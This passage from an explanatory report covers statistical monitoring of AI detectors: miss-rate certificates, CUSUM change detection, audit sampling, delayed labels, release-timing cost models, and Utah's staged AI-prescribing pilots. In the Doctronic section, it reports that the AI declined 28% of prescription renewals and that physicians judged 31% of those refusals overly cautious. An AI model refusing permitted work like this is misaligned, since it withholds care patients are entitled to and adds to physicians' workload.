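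Yamada and colleagues ran similar tests of ASAT on photographs, again changing the shifted inputs at input 50,000. One group of shifted images was easy to tell from the normal ones (handwritten digits, house numbers and textures), and the other was harder (scenes and everyday objects). When the inputs switched from the easy group to the hard one, the miss rate temporarily exceeded the 5% target. It never exceeded the target when they switched from hard to easy, because a threshold strict enough to catch hard images also catches easy ones.

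When the shifted images changed from scenes to objects, ASAT at first exceeded the target by more than a version with a fixed scoring function did, because its retrained scoring function had specialised in scenes. It then adapted quickly. ASAT let more normal images pass than the fixed version did, both before and after the change. Yamada and colleagues also compared windows of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 shifted inputs and found the same trade-off as in the 2024 experiments.

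The violations were probably worse than they appear in the reported curves. Yamada and colleagues averaged each miss rate over the previous 50,000 inputs, which they call a more optimistic measure. If the true rate jumped from 4% to 20%, the average would be only 5.6% after 5,000 more inputs.

Neither algorithm has a proven guarantee for changing inputs. Yamada and colleagues suggest restarting ASAT whenever a separate test finds a change, so that the guarantee applies to each stable period, but they leave the analysis to future work.

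### Windows at a small shifted share

The simulated streams filled a 5,000-input window in 25,000 inputs. At the hospital's share of 0.1%, the same window would span five million scans, or almost 14 years. By the time the window contained only shifted scans from after a change, the kind of shifted scan arriving might well have changed again.

A much shorter window won't work either, because a window never produces a certificate if it holds fewer shifted inputs than the required minimum. That minimum is 59 for the exact check, about 330 for the tuned margin, and about 17,450 for the proved margin, so none of the windows in these experiments would have produced a certificate with the proved margin. Even with 10,000 shifted inputs, the proved margin is 6.6 percentage points, which is more than the 5% target.

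The hospital could use the exact check on successive windows of 59 shifted scans, each about two months long, but every window adds another chance of issuing a wrong certificate. If the true miss rate were just above 5%, the chance of at least one wrong certificate would reach 50% after 14 windows, or a little over two years. A time-uniform bound doesn't fix this by itself, because it covers one growing sample, not an endless series of new ones. For a system that runs indefinitely, the hospital needs to control how often it issues wrong certificates rather than the chance that it ever issues one.

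### Detecting a change quickly

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The aim is to signal a change as soon as possible while keeping false alarms rare. The standard method is CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page published in 1954. It works much like the betting test for certificates, but the bet is that the miss rate has gone up.

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a rise from 5% to 20%. It starts with £1 of imaginary money and updates it after each labelled shifted scan:

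- A miss multiplies the money by 0.20/0.05, or 4.
- A catch multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.
- If the money is below £1 before the next scan, the hospital tops it up to £1.

The hospital signals a change when the money reaches a limit A. The bet loses money as long as the miss rate stays at 5%. Without the top-ups, a year at that rate would typically leave so little money that making up the losses would take another 245 shifted scans after the change.

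With the top-ups, the money will also eventually reach any limit by chance. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, proves that for monitors of this type with a limit of £A, the mean time to a false signal is at least A observations. The chance of a false signal within the first m observations is at most m/A. With a limit of £10,000, the hospital would have at most a 3.7% chance of a false signal in its first 365 shifted scans.

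Both guarantees hold as long as the miss rate stays at or below 5%, so a rise from 1% to 4% doesn't need a signal.

The second guarantee is worth having as well as the first, because a monitor with a long mean time to a false signal can still often give one early. Cao gives the example of a monitor that signals immediately in 99% of cases and waits an extremely long time in the rest, so its mean time to a false signal can be arbitrarily long.

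In 1971 Gary Lorden defined the delay pessimistically, as the average for the worst possible moment of change and the worst preceding data. By this measure, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(mean time between false signals) / KL(new miss rate‖5%)

where both times are in labelled shifted inputs and KL is the divergence from the single check. As Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no procedure beats CUSUM on Lorden's measure at the same average rate of false signals.

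For a rise from 5% to 20%, the divergence is

0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.95) ≈ 0.14

With one false signal per 10,000 shifted scans, the delay is 9.21/0.14, or about 66 shifted scans. That is 66 days for the hospital if people read every scan. The formula is an approximation for when false signals are far apart, but an upper limit in Cao's appendix is close, at 76 shifted scans.

| New miss rate | Delay with one false signal per 1,000 shifted inputs | Delay with one per 10,000 |
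|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 1,203 | 1,604 |
| 10% | 334 | 446 |
| 20% | 49 | 66 |
| 50% | 8 | 11 |

Large changes show up quickly, but small ones take years. Each time false signals are made ten times rarer, the numerator grows by the same amount, which adds only 17 scans to the detection delay for a rise to 20%. The hospital might still prefer the lower setting, because one false signal per 10,000 shifted scans is one every 27 years, and it could probably tolerate one every three years.

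The bet also has to suit the change. If the miss rate rises to 10% and the hospital bets on 20%, its money still shrinks on average, so the hospital may not notice the rise for a very long time. Cao solves this by dividing the money among bets on several miss rates. Splitting it equally among ten would delay detection of a rise to 20% by about 16 shifted scans.

### When people audit only some passed scans

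The 66-day figure is based on people reading every scan, as they do in the cold start. After the first certificate, they audit only a sample of the passed scans, so most misses go unseen.

With a 20% audit, one in 96 labelled shifted scans is a miss if the true miss rate is 5%, and one in 21 if it is 20%. These shares are harder to tell apart than 5% and 20%, and fewer shifted scans get a label. The table applies the delay formula to the labelled scans and converts the result to a count of all shifted scans, again for one false signal per 10,000.

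| Audit probability | Shifted scans before the signal | Missed and never read in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66 | 0 |
| 40% | 156 | 19 |
| 20% | 306 | 49 |
| 5% | 1,204 | 229 |

Reducing the audit from 40% to 5% barely affected the miss rate in the simulations without a change, but in this table it extends the delay from five months to more than three years. The hospital therefore needs audits mainly when the shifted scans change.

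### How rare changes must be

If the shifted population keeps changing, the hospital may never finish calibrating. If changes come at random times, the average gap between them must be about nine and a half times the waiting time for the hospital to have a 90% chance of collecting all its shifted scans from one stable population.

| Shifted scans required | Mean wait | Average gap between changes needed |
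|---|---|---|
| 59 (exact check) | 59 days | 18 months |
| 354 (tuned margin) | about a year | 9 years |
| 17,450 (proved margin) | 48 years | over 450 years |

A change in the shifted inputs during the wait is dangerous because the hospital may not notice it. A clean run made up mostly of the old kind of scan is weak evidence about the new kind, as with scans borrowed from another hospital.

After completing the certificate, the hospital needs time to benefit from it. With a 20% audit, detecting a rise to 20% takes about 306 days and the next cold start takes at least another 59, for a total of at least about a year. If such a change came every year, the hospital would spend ten months relying on an expired certificate and the other two reading everything. If changes came every five years, the certificate would be valid about 80% of the time.

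Restarting after a false signal also adds work. The hospital in the bell-curve example reads 489 scans a day after its first certificate, but a restart would have it read all 1,000 a day for 59 days, which adds about 30,000 readings. This is another reason to choose the rate of false signals deliberately.

### Using unlabelled inputs to save labels

Two papers from 2026 describe methods meant to detect a rise in a model's error rate with fewer labels. Both methods deal with errors in general rather than missed shifted inputs, so the reduction in labels doesn't carry over directly to the hospital.

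Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the missing labels. People still label a few inputs, and these show how far off the guesses are:

estimated error rate = error rate on unlabelled inputs according to the guesses + average of (true error − guessed error) on the labelled inputs

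The correction makes the estimate right on average, even if the second model is poor. A good second model makes the estimate less noisy, so the monitor can signal sooner. The bound on the estimate is time-uniform, meaning it holds at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level.

In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones. When images gradually became noisier, the true error rate crossed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at around step 760, and a version that used only the labels did so at around step 800. A third method, which used no labels, never raised an alarm during the test. When a language model began to receive harder questions, the error rate crossed the level at step 280, and the alarms came at around steps 500 and 530. The average alarm time varied with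 the choice of second model, from about step 450 for the strongest to about step 509.

The unlabelled inputs cut the delay by a fifth in the first case and by about an eighth in the second. The method of Zhang and colleagues also tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which changes slowly when a system has been monitored for a long time. If a detector missed 5% of 1,000 shifted scans and then began to miss 20%, its average miss rate would take another 500 shifted scans to reach 10%. The hospital faces a further obstacle, because the second model would have to recognise the shifted scans that the detector passes.

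Cao uses unlabelled inputs differently, to decide when to buy labels. Under a tight budget, a monitor may label only one input in 100. If the error rate rises just after a label, the monitor must wait another 99 inputs before it gets any evidence. Cao proves that this wait is unavoidable for any rule that chooses labels from past labels alone. For small budgets, the worst-case delay is at least about

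ln A / KL(new error rate‖permitted error rate) + 1/b

where b is the share of inputs that people label in normal conditions. A monitor that also watches the inputs can avoid the second term when a harmful change alters them. Cao's monitor averages the inputs in blocks and requests every label in the next block if the current one looks unusual. The alarm itself still depends only on labels, because many changes in the inputs are harmless.

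Cao tested this on two tasks using US census survey data, with models trained on Californians. The income model's error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8% in South Dakota and fell to 14.9% in Washington, DC, although the inputs had changed by a similar amount in both places. Across the harmful changes in the two tasks, the best of three label-only monitors took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to signal, and the gap grew as the budget shrank.

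The method has two weaknesses. In Washington, the monitor requested more than 99.7% of all labels although nothing had gone wrong, because the budget applies only to normal conditions. The monitor could also hardly detect an increase in errors when the inputs hadn't changed. At the smallest budget, on a task about travel times, it gave no signal within 200,000 inputs in any of 500 runs. A hybrid that also used past labels to decide when to request new ones failed to signal in only 49 of the 500 runs.

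The hospital could not detect a change in the shifted scans by monitoring the average score of all scans. If the centre of the shifted scores moved up by 0.8, that average would rise by 0.0008, which is less than the sampling error in a year of traffic. Drift in the normal scans would set off the trigger far more often than a change in the shifted ones.

But the same idea works on the scores of the shifted scans that people find among the flagged ones. When the shifted curve moves from 2 to 2.8, these scores also move up towards the threshold. If the hospital knew the shape of the curve, a CUSUM on these scores would signal in about 41 days, with one false signal per 1,000 such scans. The hospital could then read every scan and confirm the rise from actual misses in about 66 more days, for a total of 107 days, compared with 306 for a 20% audit alone. The hospital should still keep the audit,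 because a new kind of shifted scan that always scores above the threshold would never appear among the flagged scans.

### Late and mistaken labels

All these delays apply only when people know at once whether a scan is shifted. In many systems, they find out much later. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the blind period. It lasts days or weeks for card fraud, where customers have to report the charges, and can last months or years for clinical predictions.

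A delay in labeling delays the monitor's signal by the same amount. If the hospital needed 90 days of follow-up to confirm that a scan was shifted, the monitor with a 20% audit would signal a rise to 20% after 396 days instead of 306. The first certificate would also come 90 days later.

Monitoring the inputs during the blind period catches only some changes. Solozobov simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of label-free measures detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that affected only the relation between the inputs and fraud. Fraudsters have a reason to produce this second kind of change by making their transactions resemble legitimate ones.

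Mistaken labels set a lower limit on the changes that anyone can detect. Tang and colleagues study streams in which up to a share ε of observations can come from any distribution at all, and this contamination may vary over time. A change in the average that is smaller than roughly ε is then impossible to find reliably, however long the monitor runs. For moderate changes above that limit, the delay is proportional to

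ln(Δ/α) / κ²

where κ is the size of the change, Δ is the number of observations before it, and α here is the permitted chance of ever raising a false alarm. The delay grows with Δ because the monitor has to keep that chance low for its whole life. With α at 5%, a change after 10,000 observations takes about 60% longer to detect than one of the same size after 100.

In the hospital's records, the contamination would be normal scans that readers have wrongly labelled as shifted. Suppose these grow from none to 2% of the entries, and the detector passes all of them. The recorded miss rate would rise from 5% to 6.9%, although the detector was working as before. The hospital could not distinguish this from a real rise by collecting more labels of the same quality, so it needs a second reader here too.

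## Deciding when to stop waiting

Each additional shifted scan lets the hospital set a better threshold, but requires another day of reading 1,000 scans. At some point the improvement is no longer worth the extra day. That point depends on what the hospital does in the meantime and who bears the consequences.

### Three ways to spend the wait

If people check everything, as in the cold start, the cost falls on the readers. Shifted scans get past them only through human error.

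Running the detector uncertified puts the risk on patients. In the bell-curve example with shifted scores centred on 2, people using the usual threshold would read about 50 scans a day instead of 1,000, but the detector would miss 36% of shifted scans, or about 21 in 59 days. Running uncertified would be better overall if one miss were less bad than having people review about 2,600 scans, but the hospital can't calculate that figure without the miss rate, which it is waiting to find out.

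The hospital can also hold the system back. Some patients then wait longer for an answer, and staff spend time the system would have saved. The delay is still useful if the detector scores scans in the background while people read and label them. If nobody records which scans were shifted, waiting a year brings the hospital no closer to a certificate.

### The price of one more shifted scan

Suppose people check everything until k shifted scans have arrived, and the hospital then fixes its threshold for good. Let c be the cost of one review and H the number of inputs the system will handle afterwards. A simple model of the cost is

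cost = c × k/γ + c × a × H/√k

The first term is the reading done during the wait. The second is the cost of false alarms beyond those at the best threshold, which arise because the hospital has set its threshold from limited data. The constant a depends on the detector. The square root comes from sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√k. The theorem of Vishwakarma and colleagues has nearly the same form, since the number of shifted inputs it requires to get within η of the target miss rate grows as 1/η², apart from a logarithm.

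Waiting for one more shifted scan costs c/γ and saves about c × a × H/(2k^(3/2)) in later false alarms. The best time to stop is when the two are equal, which gives

k* = (aγH/2)^(2/3)

The price of a review cancels out of the calculation. Over ten years the hospital handles 3.65 million scans, about 3,650 of them shifted. With a = 1, k* is about 149 shifted scans, which take about five months to arrive.

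| Shifted scans before release | Reviews during the wait | Extra false alarms afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 59,000 | 475,000 | 534,000 |
| 93 | 93,000 | 378,000 | 471,000 |
| 149 | 149,000 | 299,000 | 448,000 |
| 234 | 234,000 | 239,000 | 473,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 115,000 | 1,115,000 |

Any count between 93 and 234 gives a total within 6% of the minimum, so rough guesses for a and H are good enough. In the bell-curve example, a is about 1.9 after 59 scans and 1.5 after 1,000, and using 1.6 would give a k* of about 204.

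The formula depends on γ and H only through their product, the number of shifted inputs the system will receive in its lifetime. If 1% of scans were shifted, k* would be 693, but the hospital would receive that many shifted scans in 69 days. If only 0.01% were shifted, k* would be 32, but any certificate at these settings requires at least 59 shifted scans, so the hospital would have to wait about 590 days.

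With a = 1, this floor of 59 determines when to stop waiting if the hospital expects fewer than about 900 shifted scans, which here means a lifetime of less than two and a half years. If the supplier replaced the model every year, each replacement would invalidate the old threshold, and the hospital would spend about 16% of each year in a cold start.

### When a miss costs far more than a review

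The model so far ignores misses. Let M be the cost of a miss, measured in reviews. If the detector would miss a share α of shifted scans after release, each shifted scan that arrives during the wait saves αM on average, because a person reads it. The net price of waiting for one more falls from 1/γ to 1/γ − αM, and the best count becomes

k* = (aH / (2(1/γ − αM)))^(2/3)

At M = 1,000 the count rises only slightly, from 149 to about 154. It reaches 237 at M = 10,000 and about 1,100 at M = 19,000. At M = 20,000 the net loss from waiting falls to zero, so the hospital should never release a detector that misses 5%.

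If misses are very harmful, the hospital would do better to choose a stricter target than to wait longer, because it would use the extra data to lower its threshold until the detector missed nearly 5% of shifted scans. In the bell-curve example, preventing one more miss at the 5% threshold takes about 3,600 extra false alarms, so 5% is the right target only if a miss is as bad as about 3,600 reviews. If a miss is as bad as 20,000 reviews, the best threshold misses 0.6% of shifted scans and flags 69% of normal ones. Certifying that miss rate takes about 480 shifted scans in a row without a miss. If a miss is as bad as 100,000 reviews, the required run takes 17 years and the detector would flag 90% of normal scans, so the hospital might as well keep reading every scan.

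### Letting the results decide

The count k* is fixed before any scan arrives. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, instead uses the results to determine when to stop. It compares two hypotheses, say miss rates of 2% and 5%, and stops when the evidence for one over the other reaches an upper or a lower limit.

The betting test certifies the detector when £1 of imaginary money grows to £20, but it has no lower limit. Wald's version adds one. If the money falls to that limit, the hospital gives up on the current threshold and tries a higher threshold or another detector. Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of passing a detector that misses 2% of shifted scans, and only a 5% chance of passing one that misses 5%. The limits are then about £16 and £0.21, and two misses among the first ten shifted scans would be enough to give up.

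By Wald's approximations, this test takes about 157 shifted scans on average if the miss rate is 2%, and 82 if it is 5%. A single check with similar error rates takes 234 scans. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average at either miss rate.

Bayesian optimal stopping also assigns a loss to each observation. The hospital starts with a probability for each possible miss rate, a loss for each further shifted scan (here 1,000 reviews) and a loss for each wrong decision. It keeps waiting as long as better decisions are expected to reduce the loss by more than further waiting adds. The hospital finds the best rule by working backwards from the end of the system's life.

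A Bayesian stopping rule can stop well before 59 catches, but its safety depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose the hospital believes the miss rate is either 1% or 20%, with equal probability. After 14 catches in a row, the probability that the rate is 20% falls below 5%. But if the true rate is 10%, which the hospital had ruled out, the detector would still catch 14 in a row 23% of the time. A Bayesian calculation is therefore risky for deciding whether to issue a certificate, though it is a good way to decide whether to keep waiting after one has been issued.

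### Loosening the threshold gradually

The cost model describes what researchers who study bandit problems call explore-then-commit. In these problems, a gambler pays for every play while trying to find the best of several slot machines. Under explore-then-commit, the gambler tries each machine a set number of times, then plays only the apparent best. In the worst case, the gambler's losses grow as the 2/3 power of the number of plays, whereas strategies that keep learning can hold the growth close to the square root.

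The hospital's costs follow the same pattern. With a single stopping date, the lowest total is 3k*/γ, which grows as H^(2/3). Suppose instead that the hospital releases the detector after 59 shifted scans and lowers the threshold a little with each new one. The extra false alarms then shrink as it goes along, and the total is roughly

59/γ + 2a(√(γH) − √59)/γ

For ten years with a = 1, this comes to about 164,000 reviews, compared with 448,000 for the best single date.

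This comparison overstates the benefit of gradual loosening because it assumes that later labels are as informative as those from the cold start. When people audit only a fifth of the passed scans, a shifted scan may provide only about a fifth as much information. The total would then be about 260,000, plus the audits. In the bell-curve example, the audits come to about 128 scans a day, which is more than the whole saving. But the hospital needs audits under either plan to notice a change in the shifted scans. Repeated adjustment also requires a time-uniform bound, which delays the first release somewhat.

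None of this shortens the cold start. No threshold qualifies before the 59th shifted scan, so the reading load doesn't fall until then. The hospital could reduce reading sooner by giving the detector only part of the traffic. After 14 catches in a row, the miss rate is below about 20%, so if a random quarter of scans went through the detector and people read the rest, the hospital as a whole would still miss at most 5%. But the patients in that quarter would face up to four times the agreed risk. By the same reasoning, the hospital could meet its target without any detector by leaving a random 5% of scans unread.

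### Utah's staged release

On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah, a staged release of an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. For the next 500 patients, the system prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

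The company's own description, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), differs in places. In it, two physicians approve each of the first 100 prescriptions, and the last stage includes a monthly review of a 10% sample. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

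If physicians found nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the overall error rate would be below about 3%, with 95% confidence. But the rule also allows five disagreements in 100, and the upper limit on the disagreement rate would then be about 10%.

Either limit applies to the mix of patients who enrol, most of whom presumably have ordinary acne. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of patients are atypical, for example because they have a different skin disease that looks like acne. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 patients is atypical, in which case the first stage provides no evidence about atypical patients. The 500 patients in the second stage would include about five, and correct decisions on all five would show only that the error rate for atypical patients is below 45%. Collecting 59 atypical patients would take about 5,900 patients with full review, or 59,000 if physicians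 reviewed only a tenth of cases.

Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Even if the system handled every one correctly, a test set collected in advance may not include the kinds of inputs it will meet after deployment.

The schedule is still reasonable for acne, because mistakes should usually do little harm. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the system covers only topical treatments, excludes severe acne and chooses from pre-approved treatment pathways. Physicians also review every case with a side effect or an escalation. In the cost model, a low penalty for a miss and a one-year horizon both favour early release. The same schedule would be hard to defend for the hospital's scans, where a miss could leave a tumour undetected.

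### Two earlier pilots

Utah had already used similar stages for AI systems that renew existing prescriptions. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review every renewal before it is issued for the first 250 patients, and after it is issued for the next 1,000. They then check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

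A second company, Legion, renews psychiatric prescriptions under the same request counts. The Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement with physicians above 98% for its first 250 requests and above 99% for the next 1,000. These rules allow at most four and nine disagreements, which would put the upper limits on the true disagreement rate at 3.6% and 1.6%. A company that wanted to show a rate below 1% would need fewer disagreements than the rules allow.

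Legion's stages count requests, whereas Doctronic's count patients. The difference matters if the same patients keep returning, because several requests from one patient are not independent evidence. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients returned almost immediately for a second or third prescription (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

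After seven months, Doctronic was still in its first stage. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. The system declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of these refusals overly cautious.

Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. This amounts to lowering a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms, and it can increase misses. Under a strict rule, the count would then start again with fresh cases, as it would for a retrained detector.

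Pavelle also cited 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States from people not taking their medicines, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. Staying in the first stage doesn't cause all of that harm, because patients can still get renewals once a physician approves them. The wait directly takes up physicians' time, which may limit how many patients can be served.

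The size of the benefit from moving on is unclear. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits, because most outcome measures were scheduled for later stages. This makes the trade-off hard to calculate, since the state will learn how much benefit the delay withheld only after the delay ends. The state's medical licensing board, however, wanted the pilot suspended at once, according to Fierce Healthcare. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter about the pilot, and the state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

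### What a release rule should count

All three pilots count total cases, and Nolla's adds minimum times. How much either says about unusual cases depends on how common those are.

| Release after | Shifted inputs expected at a 1% share | Chance of none | Shifted inputs expected at a 0.1% share | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases | 1 | 37% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 600 cases | 6 | 0.2% | 0.6 | 55% |
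| 1,250 cases | 12.5 | under 0.001% | 1.25 | 29% |
| 59 shifted inputs | 59 | none | 59 | none |

A rule based on time has the same weakness. If the hospital released its detector after 59 days and only 0.02% of scans were shifted, the detector would have seen about 12 shifted scans. Even if it caught all 12, its miss rate could still be as high as 22%. A rule based on the number of shifted scans would have made the hospital wait about 295 days.

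To count shifted inputs, reviewers must record whether each case was unusual as well as whether the decision was right, and somebody has to define "unusual" beforehand. A company that wants to finish early has a reason to count borderline cases as unusual, because they are easier than truly unfamiliar ones. Doctronic's early results came from reviews by its own physicians, although Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has begun an independent review. An outside reviewer would be even more important for a count of unusual cases.

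A minimum time is still useful because it allows side effects to appear and prevents the whole sample from coming from a single busy week. The hospital could require 59 independent shifted scans and at least two months, whichever takes longer. It should also decide in advance what to do if the scans don't arrive. For example, it could review the plan after six months but keep reading everything until the count is complete.

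Another option is to require a separate count for each kind of case. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary of the Doctronic pilot, describes the 250 reviewed renewals as a requirement for each class of drug, although the draft agreement refers to the first 250 patients. A separate count for each class would prevent reviews of common drugs from ending the review requirement for rare ones. But it works only for kinds of cases that the agreement can list, and atypical patients within a class could still be missing from the 250.

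### What proposals for medical monitoring ask for

Most medical AI tools have less of a monitoring plan than Utah's pilot programs do. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing checks as manual, sporadic and reactive, and note that the FDA's own guidelines call for statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use.

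Dolin and colleagues propose treating monitoring as a series of formal tests with stated error rates. One group of tests checks whether the patients, or the relation between their data and the right answer, have changed since before deployment. If so, another test checks whether performance has dropped by more than a margin τ, which should reflect what matters clinically. A further test identifies subgroups in which errors concentrate, because these may not show up in average performance. Since correct labels are scarce after deployment, Dolin and colleagues also want methods that need few of them, such as checking repeatedly as data arrive and choosing which cases to label.

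These tests suit the hospital once it has a certificate. They help less during the cold start, because they compare performance after deployment with performance before it, and the hospital has no earlier miss rate.

The burden of proof also differs. A test for a drop in performance starts by assuming that nothing has got worse, so when labels are few it usually raises no alarm and the system stays in use. A certificate starts by assuming that the miss rate is above the target, so people keep reading every scan until there are enough labels to rule that out. If a regulator required only the test for a drop, a detector that had missed 36% of shifted scans since its first day could pass every time.
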